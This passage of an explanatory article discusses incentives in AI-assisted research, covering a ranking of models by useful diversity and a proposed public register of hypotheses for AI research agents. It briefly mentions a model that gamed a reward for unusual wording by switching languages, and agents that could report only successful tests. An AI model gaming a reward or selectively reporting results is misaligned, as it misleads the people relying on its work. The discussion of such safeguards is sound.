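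Such a ranking would have to count only useful differences. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to make their models odd. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model for unusual wording, it started switching languages. Useful differences are easy to identify in the electrolyte example because the ten good answers are known. For open research questions, someone would have to judge or test the ideas.

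### A public register of hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues propose that AI research agents record every hypothesis in a public database before testing it, which the agent's software could do automatically. The main purpose is to prevent selective reporting, since an agent that runs thousands of tests can easily present only the successful ones. The database would also preserve failures, and developers could use it to train models to propose hypotheses that others have not. Registration is already compulsory for clinical trials, but Bisht and colleagues report no test of such a database for AI hypotheses, and they expect that it will be difficult to get researchers to agree on one and use it.

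A register could also help laboratories coordinate. In Raghavan's example, two laboratories that choose without knowing each other's plans find a total value of 3.6 on average. If one laboratory sees that the other has taken the carbonate and chooses the ceramic instead, they find 5. The laboratory choosing the ceramic would do so willingly, because the ceramic is worth 2 to it and half of the carbonate is worth only 1.5.

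But the laboratory that registers first gets the better option, so every laboratory has a reason to claim as many hypotheses as possible. An agent can write thousands in a day, and claims that nobody intends to test could discourage others from testing good ideas. A laboratory might also hide its best hypothesis to avoid helping rivals. The register would therefore need rules about how long a claim lasts and how soon others can see it. Even with good rules, the register would not change the career incentives that Traberg and her colleagues blame. A laboratory might see that nobody has claimed the ceramic and still choose the carbonate because that work is easier to publish.
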